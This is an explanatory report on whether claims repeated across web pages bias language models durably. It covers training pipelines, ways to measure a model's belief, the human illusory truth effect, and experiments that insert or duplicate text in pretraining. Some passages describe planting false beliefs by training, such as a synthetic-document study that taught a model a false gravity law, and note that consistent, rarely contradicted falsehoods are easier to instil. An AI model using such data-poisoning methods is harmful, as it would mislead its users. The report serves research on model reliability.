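# Whether repeated text on the web creates lasting bias in language models

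## What repetition, belief and durability mean for a trained model

A large language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, where some claims appear far more often than others. A claim may appear on thousands of pages because writers copy one another, because it makes a good story, or because a government or company wants it there. The question is whether frequent repetition in the training text can make a model favour a claim regardless of its truth, and whether that preference lasts.

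Suppose 5,000 web pages state that knuckle cracking leads to arthritis and 12 explain why this is wrong. A model trained on all 5,012 pages may well give the popular version when asked about knuckles. The numbers are invented, but the misconception is real. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of ways AI systems mislead people, cites it as an example of the errors that language models often repeat. According to the survey, GPT-4, then among the strongest models, answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in a benchmark of such misconceptions. A wrong answer does not prove that the page count caused it, because the false version may also be shorter, more confidently worded or closer to the wording of the question. An experiment has to separate frequency from all of these. "Artificial truth" has no established technical meaning, but it would suit a claim that a model treats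 as true because it is common.

### From web page to answer

Developers collect web text with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the text of the pages it reaches. If forty news sites carry the same agency story, the crawler may save forty copies. Developers then filter out spam, gibberish, abuse and pages in unwanted languages. A calm, well-spelled article claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis passes these filters as easily as its correction does. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) likewise notes that existing filters target patterns such as spam and toxicity and were not designed to catch plausible sentences that contradict established facts.

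Next, deduplication software looks for identical or nearly identical passages and keeps one copy of each. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats across the whole collection. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on building and governing AI that does not lie, describes the result as imitation of what humans would say or write in a given context. Training favors true sentences only to the extent that they are common in the text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) concludes that a model that represents web text faithfully should assign some likelihood to the false statements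 in it.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers and feedback on its own answers. Trainers can correct a popular misconception at this stage if they think of it, but they cannot check every claim on the web. Some developers later update a model with continued pretraining, or further next-token training on new text, and a repeated claim can also influence the model during this training.

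Many assistants also retrieve web pages when a user asks a question and give them to the model as input. Neither this retrieval nor repeating a claim in a prompt changes the model's weights. A falsehood that comes from retrieved pages can disappear when the search results change, but one learned in training stays until someone trains the model again. The two look alike in an answer, which makes a chatbot with web search harder to audit.

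### Three kinds of repetition

The 5,000 pages on knuckles could be one article copied 5,000 times, 5,000 articles by different people, or a mixture. A verbatim duplicate is a passage that appears word for word more than once in the training text. A restatement is the same claim in different words or in a different document. Repetition also occurs when a developer trains a model on the same data several times, even if each document appears in the data only once.

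Deduplication removes verbatim duplicates and close variants. It misses restatements such as "knuckle-cracking causes arthritis" and "my grandmother ruined her hands by popping her joints", which share almost no words. It also doesn't affect repeated passes over the data, since it happens before training begins.

The effect of deduplication on the balance between a falsehood and its correction therefore depends on how the falsehood spread. If 4,901 of the 5,000 pages repeating it carry one syndicated article and the other 99 are independent, perfect deduplication leaves 100 pages against 12 distinct corrections. If all 5,000 are independent, the ratio doesn't change. Nor does it change if the model trains on the data twice, since that doubles both sides. In practice, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues note in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, even aggressively deduplicated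 collections retain some repetition.

Interpreting an experiment on repetition requires knowing whether it repeated a passage or a claim. A model trained on one passage a hundred times may have learned to complete that passage and little else. A hundred different documents that state the same claim give the model many contexts in which to produce that claim, which is closer to what people fear from a popular error or a propaganda campaign.

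### How researchers measure a model's belief

In this report, a model's belief is its measured preference for one claim over a rival claim. The term does not imply inner experience. Researchers usually measure this preference by comparing the probabilities of the rival answers, by examining what the model writes freely, or by testing whether its answers stay consistent when challenged.

For relative probability, Churina and colleagues use the difference between two log-likelihoods:

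ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

One test question asks which animal runs the fastest, with "cheetah" as the correct answer and "tiger" as the false one. If a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.30 and "tiger" 0.10, ΔLL is the natural logarithm of their ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are swapped, ΔLL is about −1.1. A positive value counts as a correct belief and a negative one as a false belief. The measure is sensitive to shifts that don't change the model's answer. For example, ΔLL can fall from 3 to 0.5 while the model still answers "cheetah". But it compares only two answers, and the model might give a third a higher probability than either.

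The score for an answer of several tokens is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Churina and colleagues present this sum as comparable across answers of different lengths, but each additional token can only lower it, so longer answers tend to score lower. Few of their answers have more than one token, which limits the effect on their results. More generally, a phrase can score well because it is familiar. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, treats the average probability of the tokens in a model's replies as a measure of how likely the text was to be generated, not of the model's belief in its answer.

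Free-form answers are closer to what users see, but they need grading. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use another language model to judge whether a reply fits the true or the false version, and they discard replies that don't clearly fit either. Churina and colleagues keep "ambiguous" as a separate category, which typically holds 25 to 35% of the replies in their experiments. The two studies' percentages of false answers are therefore not directly comparable.

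A researcher can also ask the model how probable a claim is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many responses, then measures how much of the predictive power a single stated probability retains. It retains over 90% for the best models but is a much poorer summary for weak ones, which is a problem because controlled training experiments often have to use small models.

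Consistency under challenge means that a model keeps its answer when the question is reworded or when someone openly pushes back. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tests 16 models on six benchmarks, using many equivalent versions of each question, and finds that answers that shift less are more likely to be correct. This association holds across benchmark questions, but a repeated falsehood could well be an exception. A model might produce a very common error as consistently as a fact, so consistency is better evidence of how firmly the model prefers an answer than of whether the answer is true.

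Slocum and colleagues use harder tests. They tell the model that its recent training contained something false and ask it to answer from common sense and first principles. They give it a text that assumes the false claim and ask it to find the errors. They also have a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Separately, they check whether the model uses the claim in practical work. For example, after training the model on documents in which cakes are baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, they check whether it writes the higher temperature into the code for a smart oven.

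These measures can give different results for the same model. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, to teach a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance would cut the pull to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under the true inverse square law. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to critique a text that asserted the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Whether the training appeared to succeed therefore depended on the test, so a claim that a model "believes" a falsehood is incomplete without specifying the measure.

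### Four tests of durability

A bias is durable if the model still prefers a claim after some later event. These events differ enough that each needs its own test.

Further training on other text changes a model's weights, so a preference that looked solid at the end of an experiment may fade after the model trains on a few billion tokens about unrelated subjects, such as gardening or tax law. An experiment can test for forgetting by using text that never mentions the claim, or for resistance by using text that contradicts it.

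Post-training is a separate obstacle to lasting bias because it changes how the model behaves as an assistant. It could teach a model to answer correctly that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, while the underlying token probabilities still favour the claim that it does. An experimenter would then need to check both, since free answers alone would miss the remaining preference and probabilities alone would overstate the harm to users.

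Correcting a model or arguing with it in conversation does not change its weights. A user who gets a model to correct an error will meet the same error in the next conversation unless the product stores a memory of the exchange. The four-turn debate of Slocum and colleagues tests how well a claim holds up when challenged within a conversation, but not whether it would survive further training.

The last test of durability is whether a bias reappears in a newly trained model. A model trained from scratch inherits no weights from its predecessor, so a bias can return only through the data, either because the old pages are still on the web when it is crawled again or because the new collection includes text that older models wrote. This kind of durability depends more on the web than on any one model. It is also independent of the other three kinds, since a preference that a model drops after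 the mildest argument could still reappear in every new model for as long as the pages stay up.

### The illusory truth effect in people

Psychologists have studied a human counterpart, the illusory truth effect, for almost fifty years. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate 60 plausible statements that few college students would know to be true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, with increases for both true and false statements. Ratings of statements that appeared only once did not change.

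Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies and measured the effect in two ways, by comparing ratings of the same statement at its first and later appearances and by comparing repeated statements with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, report these effect sizes as 0.39 and 0.53 standard deviations of the ratings, respectively. Their own analysis covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak or negative results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The corrected effect is small, but the evidence for it is strong. Repeating the gist worked at least as well as repeating the exact words, although only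 16 of the 366 effect sizes concerned gist.

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know enough to reject it. Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" and checking after the experiment what each participant knew. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month, with average truth ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, found that the effect grows with the number of exposures, at least up to 27, the most they tested.

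Churina and colleagues compare the human effect to a model trained on 5,000 copies of an error, but only as an analogy. The leading explanation for the human effect is that people find a familiar sentence easier to process (fluency) and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Pretraining involves no judgement of truth that could go wrong in this way. Its objective is to raise the probability of text that occurs, so a model that gives a common falsehood a high probability meets the training objective. The amount of repetition also differs, since 27 exposures is a lot in a laboratory study but very few on the web.

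The human results on labels may also not carry over to models. Ye and colleagues found that when people received a cue that a statement was false, the average effect reversed to −0.18, meaning repetition made the statement seem less true. Only training experiments can settle whether a label in a training document does the same for a model. Models also differ in how they respond to repetition in their input. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) placed language models as agents in a simulated social network and found four patterns of response to repeated posts, including no effect on perceived truth and mild scepticism towards repeated content. Training decisions seemed to matter more than model size or family.

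## Theory and small-scale tests of what training does with contradictory claims

Pretraining lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, summed over the whole collection of text. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. This definition is enough to work out what an idealised model learns from pages that contradict each other.

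### Why training reproduces frequencies

Suppose 100 pages ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Seventy give the correct answer and 30 the false one, each answer is a single token, and nothing else on the pages distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives the false answer the probability q and the correct answer the remaining 1 − q, its total loss on the answers is

L(q) = −70 log(1 − q) − 30 log q

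The loss is lowest where 70/(1 − q) = 30/q, which gives q = 0.3. With T true and F false statements, the minimum is at q = F/(T + F), so a model at this minimum gives the false claim a probability equal to its share of the statements.

A model that gave the correct answer a probability higher than the 70% that matches the data would have a higher loss. At 99%, its average loss per page would be 1.39, because the loss on each of the 30 false pages would be 4.6. At 70%, the average is 0.61.

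If the false claim spreads while the number of correct pages stays at 70, the probability of the false answer rises gradually. It is 60/130, or 46%, with 60 false pages and 80/150, or 53%, with 80. A chatbot that always gives the most likely answer switches abruptly from right to wrong as the number of false pages rises from 69 to 71. One that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities is wrong in 30% of its replies at the start, then in 46%, then in 53%. Only the ratio of false to correct pages matters in this idealised case, so three false pages with no correct ones are worse than 80 false pages against 70 correct ones.

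Real models only approximate this minimum. They may be too small to store every claim, a rare claim may appear too few times for them to learn it, and the same claim appears in many wordings. Even so, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model trained on real text recalls common facts more reliably than rare ones.

### Ten sources, or one source ten times

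Suppose a careful reader starts undecided about a claim and thinks each source is 1.5 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent source that makes the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, so ten bring the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If nine of the ten copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence. The odds then stay at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

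The cross-entropy loss does not discount repeated statements. Each occurrence adds one term to the sum, a copy counts as much as an original, and the formula does not include where a sentence came from. Deduplicating the training data provides part of this discount, but only for copies that share their wording.

A careful reader and a frequency-matching model can assign very different probabilities to the same claim. If 70 pages paraphrase one false article and 30 independent pages correct it, the reader counts one source against 30 and favours the correction by more than 100,000 to 1, while the model gives the falsehood a probability of 70%.

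The frequency-matching model also behaves very differently from a gullible reader when sources are independent. If 70 independent pages support the truth and 30 oppose it, the careful reader would reach odds of about 11 million to 1 in favor of the truth, since 40 more sources support it than oppose it. The model would still give odds of 7 to 3, because its output matches how often each claim appears.

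### When nearby text reveals the kind of source

The derivation assumed that nothing on the page distinguishes true statements from false ones. But a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so it can learn different frequencies for different contexts. If all 70 correct answers appeared on medical sites and all 30 false ones in a forum with a recognisable style, the model could give the correct answer after medical prose and the false one after forum chat. Its loss would fall from 0.61 to almost zero. Its answer to a user would then depend on whether the conversation was more like the medical sites or the forum.

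Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, proposed that context can carry this information even without differences in style. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that in natural text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that claims the moon landing was a hoax would then be more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

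To check this, they used a collection of articles in which annotators had labelled mentions of events by whether the events happened. Of the 71,274 mentions labelled as certain, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread randomly across articles, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

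The labels are a poor measure of misinformation. As Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAVEN-FACT*, which introduced the collection, annotators judged each event from the text alone. They labelled an event certain-false when the article presented it as not having happened, like the explosion in "the bomb did not explode", even though that sentence may be accurate. An article about a failed attack would naturally mention several things that did not happen, so the doubling shows that denied events cluster but is only weak evidence that misinformation does too.

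What would follow if the hypothesis were true is easier to establish. Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy data set of four-token sequences, each with a subject, an attribute of that subject, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a proportion ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge on the last token. One that notices whether the first attribute is correct knows which kind of sequence it is reading. With a large number of possible attributes, this knowledge lowers the loss on the last token by

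H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is a full bit when half the sequences are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Ordinary next-token training can therefore favour a model that tracks truth, though the incentive shrinks as falsehoods become rarer.

A one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind most language models, learned to track whether a sequence was true, but slowly. When 99% of the training sequences were true, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and kept predicting them even after a false first pair. Its internal activations did not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, it became less confident in the memorised answer after a false first pair. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple English sentences went through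 the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a released model from Meta, on questions about which language a person speaks. It assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continues any pattern in its prompt might behave the same way.

In the toy model, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often, and false attributes are drawn at random. The model learned to separate the usual answer from unusual ones. If a single false claim were repeated more often than its correction, the same mechanism would lead the model to treat the falsehood as the normal answer and the correction as a sign of an unreliable page.

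### The persona account

Style is a more visible clue for the model. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that many "agents" write the text of the web, such as news organisations, encyclopedias and conspiracy sites. Agents that tend to be truthful may also share features such as formal prose and agreement on certain facts. The paper calls a group of such agents a truthful persona. A model that infers from a prompt whether the writer fits this persona can continue the text truthfully or untruthfully to match, on a subject where truthful and untruthful writers disagree.

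Some of the evidence comes from Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Alpaca's internal activations as it processed each question, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Since the activations came from the question alone, the classifier probably picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

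They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164, which concerned unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. Human graders gave lower scores in the same pattern, rating 32% of answers truthful before training, 58% after training on truthful answers and 7% after training on false ones. Training on two ordinary question-answering datasets brought no improvement, so familiarity with the format does not explain the gain.

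Learning to answer "no" might explain some of the effect on TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the correct reply. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. The results are stronger evidence that training can make a model generally less truthful than that it can make one generally more truthful.

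To control where such a tendency comes from, the researchers built an artificial world in which named agents wrote equations with invented operators. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, one might turn 3 and 2 into 5 under its true meaning, addition, and into 1 under its false meaning, subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents were mostly right about every operator and others were mostly wrong. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so there was no group of generally truthful agents. A small transformer trained on these equations was also shown new agents using three operators, and then had to predict their answers with a fourth.

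When the data contained a truthful group, the model predicted true answers for a new agent with a truthful record. Without such a group, it predicted false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because the training agent with the most similar record had been wrong about the fourth operator. The model had seen the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but it generalised truthfulness only when truthful writers had something recognisable in common.

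Classifiers applied to the small model's activations could recover the true result for more than 91% of the test equations and the false one for more than 79%, whether or not the agent was usually truthful. The researchers infer that the model computes both answers and then selects one. If large models work the same way, training an assistant to be truthful may change which answer it selects while leaving the false one available. The setting is much cleaner than the web, though, because a label identified each agent, the truthful agents agreed on nearly everything, and true and false answers were equally hard to compute.

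Personas divide the training text into groups, and a model can still match the frequency of claims within each group. A claim found mainly on conspiracy sites would lose influence when a user asks a question in neutral prose, but a misconception that careful writers also often repeat in newspapers and textbooks would keep its influence.

### Learning which sources to trust

Context can also change how much a model takes from new text during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with random strings, or tags, that stood for sources. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names in questions with invented aliases. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, for instance, a question might ask what xyz did, with "queen" as the answer. Other training examples were definitions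 that linked an alias to a name, each beginning with a tag. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with another tag never did.

The researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on this mixture and then, in a second stage, on definitions of new aliases without questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded distinguishing between the tags, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions.

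The effect also depended on how often each tag was right. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of the people, the model learned false definitions with that tag more readily than true definitions with the unreliable one. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, which suggests that it could be stronger in the much larger models in use today. It weakened when each training step averaged over more examples.

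In one unexpected result, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag when asked directly for the name behind an alias. The researchers could not explain this, although the expected effect appeared when they ran both stages together. They also used only toy data. Random tags are very different from a newspaper's reputation, so separate experiments are needed to test how a credible source changes the effect of a full false document.

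"Reliable" here means useful for predicting the rest of the training text. A model learns to trust a source when other documents agree with it, whether or not any of them is true. If 5,000 pages repeat the knuckle claim, a site that also makes the claim will look reliable on that point, and a site that denies it will not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that apparently consistent support from conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could poison a model. Learned trust could therefore make a widely shared error worse, even though it could help a model discount an isolated crank.

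### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

These experiments leave open whether training favors true claims over false ones when both are equally frequent and nothing marks their source. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its latest version withdraws some of the claims in the first.

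In one corpus, each wrong solution contained a random mistake. For example, the correct simplification of 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might give 2x + 11. In the other corpus, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. Under the rule a(b + c) = ab + c, the same expression always becomes 2x + 5. A model can learn this false rule and apply it as reliably as the correct one.

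Krestnikov measured the model's preference by adding up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, because half the training solutions for each problem were correct. Most earlier work instead compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, which exaggerates the preference for truth. Suppose a mistake could take ten forms and the model cannot predict which form a problem received. A frequency-matching model gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong form 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one on every problem, although the model gives correct and incorrect solutions equal total probability. Adding more possible mistakes raises accuracy on such comparisons ("pair accuracy")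 without making the model more likely to give the correct solution. ΔLL, the measure Churina and colleagues use, can exaggerate the preference for truth in the same way whenever a false answer could take several forms.

On the problems that appeared in both versions, Krestnikov's models scored as follows (all figures in per cent).

| Model size (parameters) | Share of correct answer, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share of correct answer, one false rule | Same, solutions of equal length |
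|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer against random errors, nine points more than if it had only matched how often each appeared in training. The same model's pair accuracy was 37 points above chance. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the probability figure was 59.4% at this size. Correct answers therefore had a real but modest advantage over random errors in these experiments.

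The smaller models' low shares do not show a preference for error. Small models spread probability over strings that were not in their training data, and the sum counts all of that probability as false. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, the largest gave the correct answer a 99.7% share, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%.

Against one consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any size. Its share was 43.5% to 48.8%, below half mainly because the false solutions were shorter and so scored higher. Among solutions of equal length, it was close to 50%. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. There the correct answer's share was 55.6% at the largest size, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The training objective therefore did not remove consistent errors in the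 main experiments, although the exception shows that a consistent error can still be at a disadvantage.

When the two sides were otherwise equal, frequency decided which one the model preferred. Krestnikov tested this on the smallest model by varying the proportions of correct and false solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when 70% of the solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were. Because a single rule gives only one false answer per problem, these pairwise scores are not distorted by splitting the false side among several answers. They measure how often the model preferred the false answer, not how much probability it gave that answer, so a model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would have preferred the false answer on every problem once false solutions passed 50%.

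Random errors had much less effect than consistent ones, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. When the training data contained four different random mistakes for every correct solution, the correct answer made up 20% of the data but received 36% of the probability in the largest of the original models. The rest was split among the mistakes, so the correct answer was still more probable than a single wrong answer in 76% of comparisons. This splitting is a flaw in the measurement, but it would help a user who sees only the most likely answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions themselves, the one trained with random errors solved 53% of the test problems and the one trained with a consistent false rule solved 36%. Many different errors may therefore do less harm to a model than a smaller number of repetitions of the same error.

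Krestnikov originally attributed this difference to compression. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to finding a shorter encoding of the text. A false rule takes little space to store, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one, so a model might assign more probability to truth because truth is more compact. The first version of the preprint supported this idea with an experiment that increased the number of false rules from one to two. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% because the two false answers split the false probability, but the full share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Another experiment lengthened a single rule to include up to 64 stored constants, and the apparent preference for truth again disappeared once the sum included every possible wrong answer. Krestnikov now presents both experiments as examples of the measurement problem, and compression only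 as a motivation for the study.

A later experiment points to predictability instead. Using models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied the method of choosing among them. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was about 55 to 57%. When one digit in the problem determined the choice, so that the model could learn the pattern, the share fell to 43 to 45%. Even then, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer that the pattern selected. Krestnikov adds that the lower share might reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a pull towards the false system, and that the two corpora did not contain the same problems.

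### From toy corpora to web text

Krestnikov moved closer to natural language by using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a consistent swap of names, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris. Models trained on the mixture preferred the original in 46 to 49% of pairs, so again they did not filter out a consistent falsehood. The more careful measure was no longer informative on this text. When a single name was swapped at random, a paragraph had about 2,800 possible false versions on average, and even a model trained only on unaltered text gave the original less than 6% of the total probability. On the open web, a false claim has no fixed list of alternatives, so nobody can calculate the share.

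In the main experiments, nothing else in the corpus contradicted the false rules, but a false claim about a disease on the web may conflict with medical statistics, patient accounts and textbook biology. In one variant, Krestnikov added checks that linked a false rule to other kinds of problem. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without the checks, and the largest in 61%, compared with 51%. These are pairwise scores, unsupported by the fuller measure, so they are only tentative evidence that contradictions elsewhere in the data can weaken a falsehood. If they can, a false date for an obscure battle should be easier to plant by repetition than a false law of physics, because much less text depends on the date.

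Toy corpora also remove uncertainty that exists on the web. Their designers know how often each claim occurs and which version is correct, and they give every statement the same format. Web pages may hedge, quote a claim to reject it, or include one bad paragraph in otherwise accurate reporting. A site may also be more reliable on cooking than on politics. Experiments with labelled agents or random tags cannot show how well a model separates these cases, or how many repetitions outweigh a good correction.

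The training was also short and simple. Krestnikov's largest models saw less than half of their corpus, and neither they nor the toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues went through post-training or later training on unrelated text. The results concern how a preference forms from contradictory data, and neither study tested whether that preference would survive further training.

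## Experiments that insert or duplicate text during pretraining

Researchers can study repetition at a realistic scale by adding chosen passages to an ordinary pretraining corpus a known number of times, or by finding passages that already occur in it many times. Such experiments can measure recitation, recall, or preference between rival claims. For example, a model recites an article on knuckle cracking if it continues the text word for word from the opening lines. It recalls a claim from the article if it can answer a question that is worded differently. It prefers the claim to a rival if it still answers that knuckle cracking causes arthritis after training on pages that deny it. The evidence on recitation and recall is good, but hardly any of these experiments included a rival claim.

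### Reciting a passage

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from their training set, the Pile. They counted a passage as extractable if a model, prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They sampled 1,000 passages for each of many bands of duplicate counts, from 2 copies to about 900.

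Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that the models recited. The models recited some passages that had only a few copies, but this was rare. The largest model recited 33% of the sampled passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450, so testing with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorised.

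Any competent model can complete some passages, such as number sequences, without having seen them. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-Neo model and to a GPT-2 model of similar size, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-Neo completed 40% of them and GPT-2 about 6%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that every claim of memorisation needs such a baseline, taken from comparable text outside the training data. Measured against a baseline of this kind, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some book passages that it would not produce in any feasible number of attempts.

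The duplicates in the Pile arose naturally, so a text with 900 copies may also be simpler than a text with two. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this confound in *Hubble* by choosing the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, and inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts between 0 and 256 times. They also trained matching models on the same corpus without the insertions. The larger model memorised texts after fewer copies than the smaller one.

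The number of copies needed to produce an effect also depended on how the effect was measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to detectably raise the passage's probability, but exact recitation increased only with 16 or more copies.

### From a recited passage to a usable fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that a model that can recite a biography may still be unable to answer questions about the person in it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

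In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences in a fixed order. In another, each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. A companion paper on knowledge manipulation, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 9.7% correct answers with the single biographies and over 96.6% with the varied ones. Larger models and longer pretraining did not fix the low accuracy with single biographies, so repeating the same text more often was not a substitute for varying its wording.

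Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause in the models' internal activations. When a model had trained on several varied biographies of each person, a simple classifier could predict a person's details from the activations at the person's name. When it had trained on only one biography per person, the information was spread over the other words of the text. Such a model can produce the birth city after the sentences that precede it in the biography, but not from the name alone.

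Real training data make this failure less severe. When the training text included question-and-answer pairs about half of the people from the start, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people, the "celebrities" of the data set, also improved answers about people with only one. The web contains many questions and answers and many celebrities, so a model could still learn to use a claim that appears in only one wording.

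Wei and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in their larger models. After training on 16 exact copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt included the rest of the text, but its accuracy fell significantly when the prompt gave only the name. At high repetition counts, a model of the same size trained on paraphrases of the biographies did better on name-only prompts than the one trained on exact copies. However, training on reworded questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, did not teach the models to answer the originals.

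If these results carry over to the web, a model would learn the claim more effectively from the differently worded articles about knuckles that survive deduplication than from the copies that deduplication removes.

Recall also grows with the number of exposures, but each additional exposure adds less. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, much as recitation did in the study by Carlini and colleagues.

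### What a single exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked step by step how a model learns a fact, which measurements at the end of training cannot show. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). This let them resume pretraining at a chosen point, with the original data in the original order, and insert new text.

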